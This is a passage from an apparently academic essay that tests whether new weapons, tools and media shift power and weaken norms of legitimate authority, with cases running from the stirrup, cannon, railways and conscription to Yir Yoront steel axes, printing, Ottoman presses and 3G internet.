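In a model by Rowthorn and his co-authors, k is the ratio of a warrior's income to a peasant's. If warriors take a third of the harvest, the society can support one warrior for every four peasants when k is 2, but only one for every twenty when k is 10. Each class grows or shrinks until its members have just enough income to replace themselves, so k depends on the resources needed to raise and equip a warrior's child. If peasants win a larger share of the harvest, they have more children until their incomes fall back to the old level. The model therefore suits farming societies near subsistence but not industrial ones.

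The price of weapons cannot explain every warrior class. Andreski himself thought most of them began with conquest. In Ankole, in what is now Uganda, Hima herders subjugated Iru farmers, made them pay tribute and denied them political rights. When conquerors keep their subjects from fighting, the participation ratio is low even if spears are cheap. A high ratio does not guarantee rights. Yagil Levy argues that military service benefits a group only if its members can turn the power they gain as soldiers into rewards in civilian life.

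### The stirrup

*Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), by the American historian Lynn White Jr., makes the best-known argument that a piece of military equipment, the stirrup, produced a social order. A rider without stirrups who struck hard with a lance risked knocking himself off his horse. With stirrups, he could hold the lance under his arm and strike with the weight of the charging horse. White argued that Charles Martel, who ruled the Franks in the early eighth century, saw this advantage and wanted more cavalry. In his account, ordinary free farmers could not afford horses and armour, so Martel seized church lands and granted them to followers who agreed to fight on horseback. Their descendants became a hereditary class that ruled the peasants around them, while free farmers lost their place in the army and much of their standing.

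This fits Andreski's ratio, but the evidence for the early steps is poor. In a joint review in 1963, Peter Sawyer attacked White's account of the stirrup and Rodney Hilton attacked his parallel account of how the heavy plough changed farming. They objected that he drew sweeping social conclusions from scanty evidence about technology. Bernard Bachrach later argued that Martel's armies made little use of the stirrup, a criticism described as particularly destructive in a review published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2016). The charge with the lance held under the arm became standard only centuries after Martel, and Frankish lords had rewarded followers with land before him, which would mean that the supposed effect began before its cause.

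White was more careful than his reputation suggests. He wrote that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter", and he pointed out that the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups but kept fighting on foot. Two societies with the same device could therefore have different armies and different ruling classes. Mounted warriors were expensive, and rulers with land but little cash often paid for them with estates. This more modest claim survives the criticism because it depends on the price of horses and armour, not on whether the riders used stirrups.

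### Castles and cannon

A castle allowed a lord with a few dozen men to defy a king for months, until the besiegers ran out of food or money. The king therefore had to bargain with him, whatever the lord's legal duties were. Large cannon shortened many sieges. Henry V of England spent about six months taking Rouen in 1418 and 1419, but thirty years later the French king Charles VII, who had excellent siege artillery, recovered all of Normandy in about a year. The economic historian Richard Bean argued in 1973 that changes in warfare between 1400 and 1600, including the new artillery, raised the minimum size at which a state could defend itself. A local lord could not afford siege artillery or hold out against it, so his actual power declined although his titles and rights stayed the same.

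Kelly DeVries and other historians of medieval warfare doubt that cannon alone centralised states. Kings had no monopoly on cannon. The dukes of Burgundy, often at odds with the French crown, owned some of the best artillery in Europe, and many towns bought their own. Many garrisons in Normandy also negotiated a surrender without waiting for a bombardment, partly because they expected no help from England.

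Engineers soon found a defence against cannon, too. By the 1530s Italian cities were building low, thick walls backed with earth, with angled bastions from which defenders could fire along every face. Sieges became slow again and defenders regained their advantage, but small powers did not regain their independence, because the new walls were so expensive. Siena spent so much on its fortifications in the 1550s that it could not pay for an army to relieve them, and it lost its independence in 1555.

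Old castles remained useful long after armies began using cannon. In 1626, the French crown ordered its subjects to demolish fortifications away from the frontiers. During the English Civil War of the 1640s, garrisons held medieval castles against artillery, and Parliament had many of those castles wrecked afterwards. Neither government would have needed to do this if cannon had already made the walls worthless. In France, nearly two centuries passed between the reconquest of Normandy and the demolition order. Nobles used that time to find other positions, such as commanding royal regiments and governing provinces, so the nobility adapted even as private fortresses declined.

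### Railways, mass armies and the vote

Although cannon had reduced the number of people who could defy a king, railways increased the number he needed to fight his wars. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, describe how railways solved the problem of getting food to large armies. Earlier armies mostly fed themselves from the land they crossed, and Napoleon's moved quickly partly because they would otherwise have starved. Trains could supply millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them. Governments found conscription attractive because paying so many soldiers a market wage would have required ruinous taxes. People also comply with conscription more readily if they think everyone must serve, so governments had a reason to stop letting the rich buy their way out.

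To test this, Onorato and his co-authors collected figures on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, including 443 country-years of war. The average wartime force grew from about 95,000 in the seventeenth century to 2.8 million in the twentieth. As a share of the population, it stayed between 1.6 and 1.8 per cent for three centuries and then doubled to 3.4 per cent. Forces were about 2 million larger on average after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war. There was no comparable jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with creating the mass army. Most of the difference between forces before and after 1859 disappears once the analysis includes the length of each country's railways. Every additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with roughly 44,000 more soldiers, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjustments for population, income, literacy,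 democracy and trends over time.

Governments that wanted large armies might have built more railways for that reason, so the correlation may exaggerate the effect of trains. Onorato and colleagues reply that states under military threat tended to take over existing railways, and that track then grew more slowly. They also compare the British army with the navy, which had much less use for trains. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150 per cent and the army by 1,231 per cent. This comparison is weaker, since Britain was fighting a land war in 1917 that would have needed many soldiers anyway. The early figures are also rough. Those for Napoleon's army give its strength on paper, according to the *Online Appendix for Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, and such figures tend to be too high. Correcting them would make the later growth look even larger, so this error does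 not undermine the case for railways.

A country can raise a large army without extending the vote. The table compares the dates Onorato and his co-authors give for universal conscription with the dates when all or nearly all men could vote. Universal conscription here means that property owners had no exemption and could not pay for a replacement.

| Country | Universal conscription | Vote for all or nearly all men |
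|---|---|---|
| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1867 to 1871 |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 |
| France | 1905 (briefly in 1793 to 1794) | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| Britain | 1916 | 1918 |

The vote followed conscription by two years in Britain and by 52 in Japan, but came before it in France. Prussia adopted universal conscription before it had any railways, though many wealthier men avoided service.

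Conscription seems to be linked to wider voting rights mainly in wartime. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) studied countries in which some men still lacked the vote, using data from 1817 onward. In countries without conscription, the chance of extending the vote to more men in a given year was about 1.5 per cent. With conscription, it was 2.3 per cent in peacetime and 11.9 per cent in wartime. The sample contains only 47 extensions, so a few wartime cases could change the last figure considerably.

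Ingesson and his co-authors used timing to test whether rulers extended the vote as a bargain with soldiers or out of fear of revolt. If it was a bargain, the vote should expand mainly during wars, when conscripts risk their lives. If it was fear, the effect should be strongest after the fighting ends, and it should include other democratic reforms. The results fit the bargain better. Conscription had no clear link with transitions to democracy in general, even right after wars, and it did not protect democracies from coups. They also checked reforms that gave the vote only to women, who were rarely conscripted, and found that conscription did not make these more likely.

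Some laws explicitly tied the vote to military service. In 1917 Canada, which was struggling to win support for conscription, gave the vote to everyone serving in its forces, including nurses and Indigenous soldiers. Italy's 1912 reform gave the vote to illiterate men under 30 who had done military service. Fear of revolution also mattered. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. They also found some evidence that war led to reform.

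Railways are a problem for Orwell's rule. No group of rebels could build such large, expensive systems, yet railways probably helped ordinary men win the vote. The price of a weapon affects who can fight independently, while supply and transport affect how many people a government must persuade or force to fight for it. Orwell considered only the price, but the number of people a government needs matters more for an argument about how much rulers depend on cooperation.

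Onorato and his co-authors think that precision weapons later reduced that number, because a government that can strike from a distance has less need of a mass army. After 1970, mobilisation fell to about its pre-1859 level. The evidence for this explanation is thinner, since the great powers fought few wars after 1970 and the link with cruise missiles disappears when both world wars are excluded. Still, Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer drafted. An institution can therefore outlast the military need that helped create it. Defenders of premise 1 can answer that both governments still needed these men as workers and taxpayers. That is true, but it makes the mass army less important to the argument.

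### Dynamite, the Kalashnikov and private guns

In *Power to the People* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin examines weapons that spread beyond government control. She distinguishes closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from open ones that the public can buy and adapt. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction, but anarchists and other revolutionaries soon adopted it. Cronin describes a wave of bombings in 52 countries between 1867 and 1934, and finds that attacks became more common as dynamite became cheaper.

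Dynamite made it easier for small groups to attack rulers, but it rarely gave them power to govern. The Russian revolutionary group People's Will blew up part of the Winter Palace in 1880 and killed Tsar Alexander II with hand-thrown bombs the following year. On the morning of his death, the tsar had approved a plan for elected representatives to advise on new laws. His son abandoned the plan and gave officials wide emergency powers, which made the state more repressive.

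The Kalashnikov rifle probably did more to change who governed. It was simple, durable and cheap, and the Soviet government distributed it to allies and insurgents around the world. Cronin links its spread to the greater success of insurgents after 1945. However, the Second World War had also weakened the European empires, and independence movements had wide support, so it is hard to tell how much the rifle contributed. Luigi Lonardo, who reviewed the book, complained that Cronin implies a causal link between access to technology and violence without explaining it. Insurgent victories also did not necessarily spread power widely. In Mozambique, whose flag shows a Kalashnikov, the movement that won independence in 1975 ruled as the only legal party until 1990. Power passed from Portugal to new rulers, which is permutation, but most Mozambicans still had no way to vote them out.

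Private guns seem to do little to restrain governments, since von Knebel reports a weak correlation between private gun ownership and democracy. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, and the rebels who overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 still needed NATO's air power. Some defenders of private gun ownership reply that armed citizens can deter repression by making it riskier for the government, even if they couldn't win a fight. But a strong deterrent should show up in comparisons between countries. The weak correlation is weaker evidence against Orwell's rule, which is about the dominant weapon of an age, because governments now have aircraft and armoured vehicles to counter rifles.

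### How Japan restricted its guns

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543, and within a few decades local smiths were supplying the country's warlords with thousands of them. The Tokugawa shoguns, who came to power in 1603, concentrated gun-making in a few places, made smiths get permission for their orders, and then bought fewer guns. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) is the best-known account of this change. Perrin thought the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, welcomed it partly because a farmer with a gun could kill an expert swordsman. He presented Japan as proof that a society can give up an advanced weapon.

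Historians of Japan dispute much of this. Conrad Totman objected that peace explains most of the decline, since the country had almost no wars after 1638 and armies at peace buy few guns. Local lords kept their arsenals, and samurai continued to study gunnery. David Howell has shown that guns were also common in the countryside, where villagers used them to hunt and to scare animals away from crops. Villagers rarely used them against officials, even during protests. Ordinary people had access to cheap weapons for two centuries without gaining a share in government, which is further evidence against a simple reading of Orwell.

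The shoguns controlled the manufacture of guns without abolishing them, and kept guns from changing who ruled for as long as they faced no serious military competition. This was unusually easy for them because by 1615 they had defeated their main rivals, whose families they later required to live in the capital as hostages, and the sea protected them from invasion. The arrangement began to fail after the United States sent warships in 1853 to demand access to Japanese ports. Domains with modern rifles helped overthrow the shogunate in 1868. The new government conscripted commoners in 1873 and banned most samurai from wearing swords in 1876.

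### Whether technology determines the outcome

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, a university textbook chapter from KPU, observes that historians often use "determinism" as an accusation of relying too much on one kind of evidence. The charge against White was largely fair, because he claimed to trace a whole social order back to one device. But weapons do have effects of their own. For example, people's beliefs about a lord's rights did not change whether his wall could withstand cannon fire.

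The political theorist Langdon Winner took a position between these extremes in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?". As Mathias Risse summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, Winner distinguished technologies that can support different patterns of power depending on their design from those strongly tied to one pattern. Roads, for example, can help most people get around or cut some of them off from jobs, whereas atomic energy requires industrial, scientific and military elites to provide and protect it.

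Railways were flexible in this sense, since both the French republic and the Russian empire used them to move mass armies. Siege artillery was closer to atomic energy because it required foundries, trained gunners and a large treasury, but a king, a duke, a sultan or a city council could still run a siege train. The guns favoured rich and well-organised governments over poor ones, but did not determine whether those governments were accountable to anyone.

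Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) offers an explanation of why societies adopt technologies that threaten their existing order, a question Winner's distinction does not answer. Dafoe argues that people have real choices about technology, especially when we look at a single invention or a short period, but that military and economic competition limits those choices over longer periods and larger areas. States and firms that reject an effective technology, or keep institutions that cannot make good use of it, tend to lose to rivals that do better. They may then copy the winners or disappear. Dafoe calls this military-economic adaptationism. It requires only that rivals exist and that adopting the technology gives a real advantage, not that technology has an inner logic.

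This theory fits Japan well, because the shoguns' control of guns lasted while competition was weak and failed when it returned. It also explains why universal conscription spread among states with very different politics. But the theory becomes circular if we call whatever survived "effective" simply because it survived. A fair test would have to identify the advantage beforehand, as some French writers did when they predicted by the 1840s that railways would transform war. Competition also selects only for what helps a state survive. In 1914, parliamentary Britain, imperial Germany and autocratic Russia were all great powers, so earlier competition had not settled which of these political systems would last.

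The cases therefore support a limited version of premise 2. A military technology can change how many people a ruler needs, or how many can resist him, without any change in the law. Where rivals are strong, a government may have to adopt the technology even if it endangers the existing order. De facto and de jure power can then differ for a long time. For roughly 40 years, Austria and Russia conscripted men who could not vote on equal terms. But no weapon considered here determined which institution would follow, and most left those in power time to respond. For example, the shoguns licensed gunsmiths, the French crown tore down walls, and wartime governments gave soldiers the vote.

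## Tools and media that bypass those in authority: steel axes, printing and mobile internet

Tools and media can weaken authority without any fighting, by giving people a second source of something they used to have to ask those in authority for, as the pumps did in the village. Steel axes, printing presses and mobile phones all did this to some degree. Each reached people while the old rules about who was in charge still stood, so each tests premise 2.

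### Steel axes among the Yir Yoront

The Yir Yoront are an Aboriginal people from the west coast of Cape York Peninsula in Queensland. The American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp lived among them in the early 1930s, when most of them still lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. His paper "Steel Axes for Stone Age Australians" (1952) is probably the best-known account of a tool upsetting a social order.

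Yir Yoront men, women and children all used stone axes, but only adult men made and owned them. Women used them most, because they had to cut enough wood to keep a fire burning day and night. Making an axe took simple skills, and the wood, bark and gum for the handle were plentiful, but the flat river country had no suitable stone for the head. The heads came from quarries 400 miles to the south, through chains of male trading partners. A Yir Yoront man gave his southern partner about a dozen spears, tipped with stingray barbs, for one head. A man could get a head for a single spear 150 miles further south, where such spears were worth more.

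Anyone else who needed an axe had to borrow one from a man, use it promptly and return it in good condition. A wife asked her husband. An unmarried woman or a young man asked a father or older brother, but a young man never asked his mother's brother, who might become his father-in-law. Men spoke of "my axe", while women and children said "your axe" or "his axe". In Sharp's view, these daily requests kept everyone's rank in place. No two Yir Yoront dealt with each other as exact equals, and whoever borrowed an axe acknowledged that the lender stood higher. Women never borrowed men's spears or fire sticks, so the axe reminded people of male authority more often than any other possession.

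In 1915 Anglican missionaries set up a station about three days' walk to the south. To raise living standards, they sold steel axes, paid for odd jobs with them and gave them away at Christmas parties. They did this regardless of age or sex, so women, young men and even children got their own axes. Many older men distrusted white people and stayed away, so a man might have only a stone axe and want to borrow a steel one from his wives or sons. Women now said "my axe". The trading partnerships weakened, and people lost some interest in the dry-season ceremonies where partners used to meet.

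Details in Sharp's paper suggest that steel mattered less than how the missionaries distributed it. Steel axes lasted longer, but people used them for little more than they had used stone ones, and Sharp reports that they spent any time saved sleeping. Steel axes had also probably reached the Yir Yoront along old trade routes long before regular contact with white people. Sharp traces the upheaval to the number of axes the mission supplied and its practice of giving them directly to women and the young. If the missionaries had dealt only with older men, the same tool might have strengthened the existing hierarchy.

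Sharp thought that women and boys welcomed their new independence, though it also left them unsure how to behave. But some husbands prostituted their wives to near strangers in return for steel axes or other European goods.

Sharp expected much worse to follow. The Yir Yoront believed that the present world copied the world of their ancestors, and that each kind of thing belonged to a clan whose ancestors had been associated with it. The stone axe belonged to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan. The steel axe was also an axe, but white people's goods belonged to the Corpse clan, because ghosts were white, and no myth settled which clan the steel axe belonged to. Sharp predicted that as more such goods arrived, people would doubt the myths, abandon them and fall into the apathy he had seen on cattle stations further south. He knew that beliefs could also stop people from adopting a useful tool. The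 Yir Yoront swam crocodile-infested rivers clinging to logs, although their northern neighbours had bark canoes and the materials grew locally, because their own ancestors had not had canoes.

### What the follow-up found

The Australian anthropologist John Taylor went to the area in 1968 to find out what had happened. His thesis, *Of acts and axes* (1984), and a later paper, *Goods and Gods*, describe Edward River, a settlement that Anglican missionaries had founded in 1938. Many of the Yir Yoront had moved to another mission, and most of Edward River's people came from neighbouring groups. But Sharp had studied some of these groups too, and Taylor argues that the prediction applied equally to them.

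The collapse had not happened. Adults and children could name their clans' totems, and Taylor could match the sacred sites they showed him to Sharp's maps. Men still owned the axes, and women still had to borrow them. This counts against premise 3, because the norm had outlasted the scarcity that was supposed to support it. It also means that any independence women had gained from owning axes did not last.

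People had dealt with the new goods partly by changing the myths. In one story about a burning hut, those who jumped out first, unburnt, became white people. Mostly, though, they felt no need to explain everything. They assumed that Europeans, like neighbouring clans, had their own "stories" to account for European things. Taylor thinks the clans' totems referred to mythical events at particular places, which gave clans their claims to land, and a steel axe threatened none of those claims. He thinks Sharp, who had recorded more than 220 totems for one clan of about 40 people, went wrong by treating totems as a catalogue of the whole universe, in which any new item would need a place. In his view, the anxiety that Sharp saw came from a temporary problem in getting a regular supply of European goods, which people solved by inviting the missionaries to settle among them.

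Much else had changed, and axes cannot explain most of it. The last big initiation ceremony took place in 1946. Missionaries banned the practice of exposing the dead on forked poles and suppressed revenge attacks. They handed out rations and later paid wages, until the Queensland government took over in 1967. Violence had also shaped the region long before the mission. Drovers killed about thirty people there in a single clash in 1864, and men from the cattle stations shot and abducted others around 1900. Sharp conceded that nobody could separate the axe's effect from those of so many simultaneous changes, and said that he used it partly as a symbol of European goods.

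By the late 1980s, Edward River suffered from widespread alcohol abuse, fighting that fairly often ended in homicide, and neglect of children and old people. Taylor says tradition had no remedy for these problems. They are serious enough to qualify his cheerful account of cultural survival, though they are not the collapse of belief that Sharp predicted.

### How much authority the older men had

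Anthropologists disagree about how much authority older men had for the axe to weaken. Nicolas Peterson describes the dispute in *Pre-colonial inequality in Aboriginal Australia* (2020). Until the 1970s the usual view, which Sharp shared, was that senior men had authority in ritual but that kinship ordered daily life. In 1979 John Bern argued that control of religion gave senior men power far beyond the ceremonies. They could prolong younger men's religious education, which delayed the younger men's marriages and let the older men take several wives each.

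Peterson's marriage figures support Bern. Among the Yolngu of Arnhem Land, across the Gulf of Carpentaria, men in their sixties averaged five wives even in the 1960s, while 28 per cent of men over 20 had none. Girls generally married by 15 and men between 25 and 30. Still, adult men rarely gave one another orders, and a man could not easily pass his position to a son, because he was in decline or dead by the time the son was old enough to build a career. Young men could therefore hope to become powerful later, but women had much less prospect of doing so. Diane Bell argued in 1983 that women had been economically independent and that colonisation created the inequality between the sexes. Peterson thinks she overstated how equal the sexes had been.

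If Bern's account also holds for Cape York, axes were a minor part of older men's power. A young man with a steel axe would still have needed older people to arrange his marriage and teach him the rituals. This would help explain why the old ranks recovered.

Europeans also brought a different kind of authority. According to Taylor, before the settlement existed, many people had some right to direct others, and most could expect to hold some of it during their lives. A European "boss" controlled a whole group, regardless of age and kinship. The people of Edward River accepted this from Europeans but not from one another. When the government made some of them councillors, police or foremen, they would not use more authority over their relatives than kinship allowed. Outsiders therefore kept the top positions, even though the government said it was preparing the community to run itself. Missionaries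 and officials had come to control access to goods, but much of the old order continued among the people they managed.

### Monopolies of knowledge

A medium of communication can create gatekeepers just as a scarce tool can. The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis developed this idea in *Empire and Communications* (1950) and *The Bias of Communication* (1951). If writing materials are expensive or a script takes years to learn, the few people who can afford the materials or read the script gain what Innis called a monopoly of knowledge. They decide what to record and who may consult it. His examples include the priests and scribes of ancient Egypt, whose difficult script kept most people from reading.

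Innis also thought that the physical properties of a medium favour certain kinds of power. Stone, clay and parchment last a long time, so they suit institutions that care about continuity, such as temples and monasteries. Papyrus and paper are light and easy to carry, so they suit governments that rule large territories. In medieval Europe, monasteries had the animal skins for parchment and the trained copyists. Paper, which townspeople could make from rags, gave merchants, lawyers and royal officials a cheaper alternative. Printing then greatly increased the number of texts that could be produced on paper. Innis thought that whoever dominated the new medium could build a new monopoly over knowledge, as he believed large newspapers had done in his own time.

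This explains why a new medium may move authority without spreading it widely. But the theory is hard to test, since a historian can usually find some medium to match the rise or fall of an empire. The Church also had less control over books in 1450 than the theory implies. By then commercial workshops had been copying manuscripts for universities and lay readers for more than two centuries. Followers of the Czech reformer Jan Hus, whom a church council burned in 1415, defied Rome and kept their own form of worship in Bohemia before Europe had a printing press.

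### Printing and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450. The Church was one of the first customers, and by 1455 printers in the city were producing indulgences, certificates that promised relief from punishment for sins. Martin Luther attacked the trade in indulgences in 1517. Printers soon found that his short German pamphlets sold very well, and they reprinted them without asking him or anyone else for permission.

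In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin tested whether printing presses helped the Reformation spread. He compared European cities that had at least one press by 1500 with cities that had none, and recorded which were Protestant in 1530 and in 1600. A simple comparison would be misleading because printers chose rich cities with many readers, and such cities might have turned Protestant anyway. Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz, where the earliest printers learned their trade. They carried it outwards, so a city close to Mainz was more likely to get an early press for reasons unrelated to its religion. He estimated the effect of presses using only the part of their spread that distance predicted.

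By this method, having a press by 1500 made a city about 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530 and 29 points more likely in 1600. These very large estimates depend on the assumption that distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing. That is debatable, because cities near Mainz were also mostly German-speaking and under a weak emperor. Rubin controlled for membership of the Holy Roman Empire and distance from Luther's town of Wittenberg, among other differences, but he could not control for every difference.

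Later studies using different methods reached similar conclusions. Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold studied the deaths of printers, which changed the number of competing firms in a city largely by chance. They found that German cities with more competition produced more Protestant literature and were more likely to write the Reformation into law. Competition mattered because a bishop or council could control one firm more easily than several. In 1485 the archbishop of Mainz had banned printing German translations without approval, but a printer could move to the next territory, where he had no authority.

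The authority the Church lost mostly passed to princes and city councils, who closed monasteries, took their property and appointed the clergy. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let rulers within the Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories, while subjects who objected could at most leave. In Catholic countries the Church rebuilt much of its position. It issued lists of forbidden books, founded seminaries to train priests and printed its own catechisms.

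Ordinary people gained the Bible in their own language and a clergy that could marry, but not much power over their rulers. In 1524 and 1525 German peasants rose against their lords. Their printed demands quoted scripture and included the right to choose their own pastors. Luther urged the princes to crush the revolt, and the princes' armies killed perhaps 100,000 peasants. Printing had spread a new argument against authority without changing the military balance between peasants and princes.

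### Ottoman guns and Ottoman books

The Ottoman Empire adopted gunpowder weapons quickly but printing very slowly. Its armies took Constantinople with huge cannon in 1453 and soon had many infantry with guns. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in the capital by 1493, and Armenians began printing there in 1567. But no Muslim subject opened a press for Turkish books in Arabic script until the 1720s.

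In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2012), Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Rubin argue that the sultans had a good reason to treat printing and guns differently. A ruler wants as much tax revenue as possible after paying to collect it. Collection costs less when subjects believe he has a right to rule, and in the Ottoman Empire religious authorities supplied much of that belief. These clerics were influential partly because they controlled religious learning, which passed from teacher to student and through handwritten books. Mass printing would let others compete with them, while guns made soldiers more effective without weakening the clerics.

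In a simplified version of the model, the ruler allows a technology if it increases tax revenue by more than it increases the cost of collecting taxes. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Ruler and technology | Taxes | Cost of collection | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sultan with neither guns nor printing | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Sultan with guns | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Sultan with printing | 108 | 45 | 63 |
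| European king without printing | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| European king with printing | 108 | 42 | 66 |

Printing makes both economies more productive, so it adds 8 to taxes in each. But the sultan loses 15 from reduced legitimacy and the king only 2, because in this account European kings had come to depend much less on the Church's blessing more than a century before Gutenberg. The sultan therefore blocks printing, even though it would make his subjects richer. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin think he allowed printing in the eighteenth century because by then he had other sources of legitimacy.

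Some of the evidence fits well. Hebrew and Armenian books posed no threat to Muslim clerics. Ahmed III finally licensed a press in 1727, for the Hungarian-born convert Ibrahim Müteferrika. The licence covered dictionaries, histories and scientific works but excluded books on Islamic law and theology, and the empire's highest religious official approved it.

There may never have been an effective ban on printing. Many books report that Bayezid II outlawed it in 1485 and that Selim I renewed the order in 1515, on pain of death. "Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?" (Kathryn Schwartz, 2017) traces these stories to European writers and finds no Ottoman text of either decree. In 1588 Murad III issued an order protecting merchants who imported printed books in Arabic script. Orlin Sabev, who studied Müteferrika's business, emphasises how slowly readers took to print. Müteferrika published only 17 titles,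 and many copies remained unsold when he died in the 1740s. Few people could read, scribes supplied those who could, and Arabic type was expensive because most letters change shape with their position in a word.

The lack of a decree does not refute the model, since a printer who expected trouble from the clerics might never have applied for a licence, which Müteferrika evidently thought he needed. But the model does not easily explain why nobody printed Turkish dictionaries and maps in 1550, if these were harmless enough to license in 1727. Weak demand better explains both this and the poor sales after the licence. Most plausibly, religious politics limited what Müteferrika could print, and a shortage of buyers caused much of the delay.

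On either reading, the religious authorities kept their position for more than two centuries after the invention of the press, and the subjects who might have gained from cheap books had to wait. If Coşgel and his co-authors are right, this is a counterexample to the fast version of premise 2, because the ruler foresaw the danger and controlled the technology, as the shoguns did with guns. It still supports the idea that the old authority depended on books being scarce. If Schwartz and Sabev are right, the case shows that an invention has little political effect where few people want to use it.

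### Mobile internet and confidence in government

Third-generation (3G) mobile networks made the internet on phones fast enough for browsing the web and watching videos. Many users had previously relied on television, radio and newspapers, which governments often owned or could pressure. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied how 3G affected people's opinion of those in power.

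Guriev and colleagues combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries, from 2008 to 2017. Respondents said whether they had confidence in the national government, the courts and the honesty of elections, and whether they thought corruption was widespread. The researchers then compared changes in opinion between regions where coverage grew quickly and regions where it grew slowly. This comparison accounts for permanent differences between regions, but phone companies may still have expanded where opinion was about to change anyway. The researchers therefore also used data on lightning, which damages equipment and slows the building of networks but has no obvious connection with politics.

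On average, going from no mobile internet coverage to full coverage reduced confidence in the national government by roughly six percentage points. The average region gained about 40 points of coverage over the period, so the typical effect was closer to two and a half points. Older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but little internet, had no such effect. This suggests that people were responding to what they read and watched, not just to being able to phone one another.

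Guriev and colleagues found the drop in approval only where governments left the internet uncensored, and it was larger where those governments censored traditional media. The drop also depended on how much corruption there was to expose. The Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore companies, exposed politicians and business people in many countries, and perceptions of corruption then rose more in regions with 3G. In the few countries with the least corruption, better 3G coverage raised approval.

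Lower confidence in government is therefore not always a loss, because citizens who stop trusting a corrupt government have corrected a mistake. On Beetham's account of legitimacy, that government's right to rule may have been defective before anyone noticed. The effect on voting is less reassuring. In Europe, Guriev and colleagues found that 3G shifted votes from governing parties to anti-establishment populists, while other opposition parties gained nothing. The governing parties lost just under five percentage points between 2007 and 2018. Power shifted through elections, so the rules for choosing a government still worked, even though survey respondents also reported less faith in those elections.

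Later research suggests that the internet does more than make voters better informed. Marco Manacorda, Guido Tabellini and Andrea Tesei (2022) studied about 82,000 municipalities in 22 European countries and found that mobile internet helped right-wing populists most in poorer areas. It also increased nationalism and dislike of strangers, which exposure to news about corruption would not explain. In South Africa, Dante Donati (2023) found that 3G reduced support for the African National Congress, which had governed since 1994, and led to more protests and closer local elections. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) reviewed almost 500 studies of digital media and politics and found that using these media tends to go with more political participation and knowledge, but also with lower trust and more polarisation. The benefits appeared mainly in autocracies and newer democracies.

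People with access to information do not always look for it. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave students in Beijing free software for getting around China's internet censorship. Nearly half never activated it, and those who did spent little time on foreign news. Students who also received small rewards for reading such news for a few months became more critical of the government and kept reading after the rewards stopped. Imperfect censorship can therefore succeed if most people are not in the habit of getting around it.

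Politicians also adapt to mobile internet. Pedro Bessone and colleagues (2022) found that when 3G reached Brazilian municipalities, members of Congress posted more on Facebook about the places that had supported them but sent those places less public money.

In September 2025 Nepal's government abruptly tried to restore its control by blocking 26 social media platforms that had not registered with the authorities. Young people had been using them to attack corruption and the luxurious lives of politicians' children. Protests followed within days, police shot demonstrators, crowds burned the parliament building and the prime minister resigned. Thousands of protesters then debated a successor on Discord, a chat platform, and favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. The president appointed her interim prime minister, with an election due the following March, although the constitution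 required a prime minister to be a member of parliament and she was not. The protesters had forced a breach of the constitution, but they then relied on a former judge, the president and a vote to give the new government authority.

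## How norms weaken when power moves

The events in Nepal suggest that a sudden shift in power need not weaken every norm of legitimate power. Premise 3 therefore needs a mechanism by which a shift in power weakens norms. There are at least four possibilities: the people who enforce a norm may lose the means to do so, people may stop expecting one another to follow it, its wording may not cover what the powerful now do, or people may stop believing the reason given for it.

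### When nobody can enforce the norm

Once a household has a pump, the village elders can no longer punish it by keeping it away from the well. Danaher and Sætra (2023) describe the general pattern in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*. Many moral rules work by penalizing people who cheat when others cooperate, and a technology can change that penalty. Anonymous comments on social media let people insult strangers without much fear of retaliation, which weakens the norm of politeness. A new technology can also strengthen a norm, including an oppressive one, by making it easier to enforce. A girl in a strict religious community could once break its rules among friends, but now someone may film her with a phone and share the video.

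Norms that bind governments often depend on someone controlling something the government needs. In 1984 the US Congress barred intelligence agencies from supporting the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Officials on President Reagan's National Security Council staff got round this by raising money from foreign governments and from secret arms sales to Iran, so Congress could no longer enforce its decision by withholding funds. But after the scheme came to light in 1986, Congress held televised hearings and a prosecutor won several convictions, though courts later overturned some of them. The norm had failed to stop these officials, but it still held for everyone else. When a norm can no longer be enforced, it weakens more widely only if other people learn of the breaches and change their behaviour.

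### When people stop expecting others to follow it

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains how that can happen in "The Rules We Live By," the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). In her account, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know it and prefer to follow it when they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they ought to follow it. She calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. Some people comply only if they also think others may punish or reward them.

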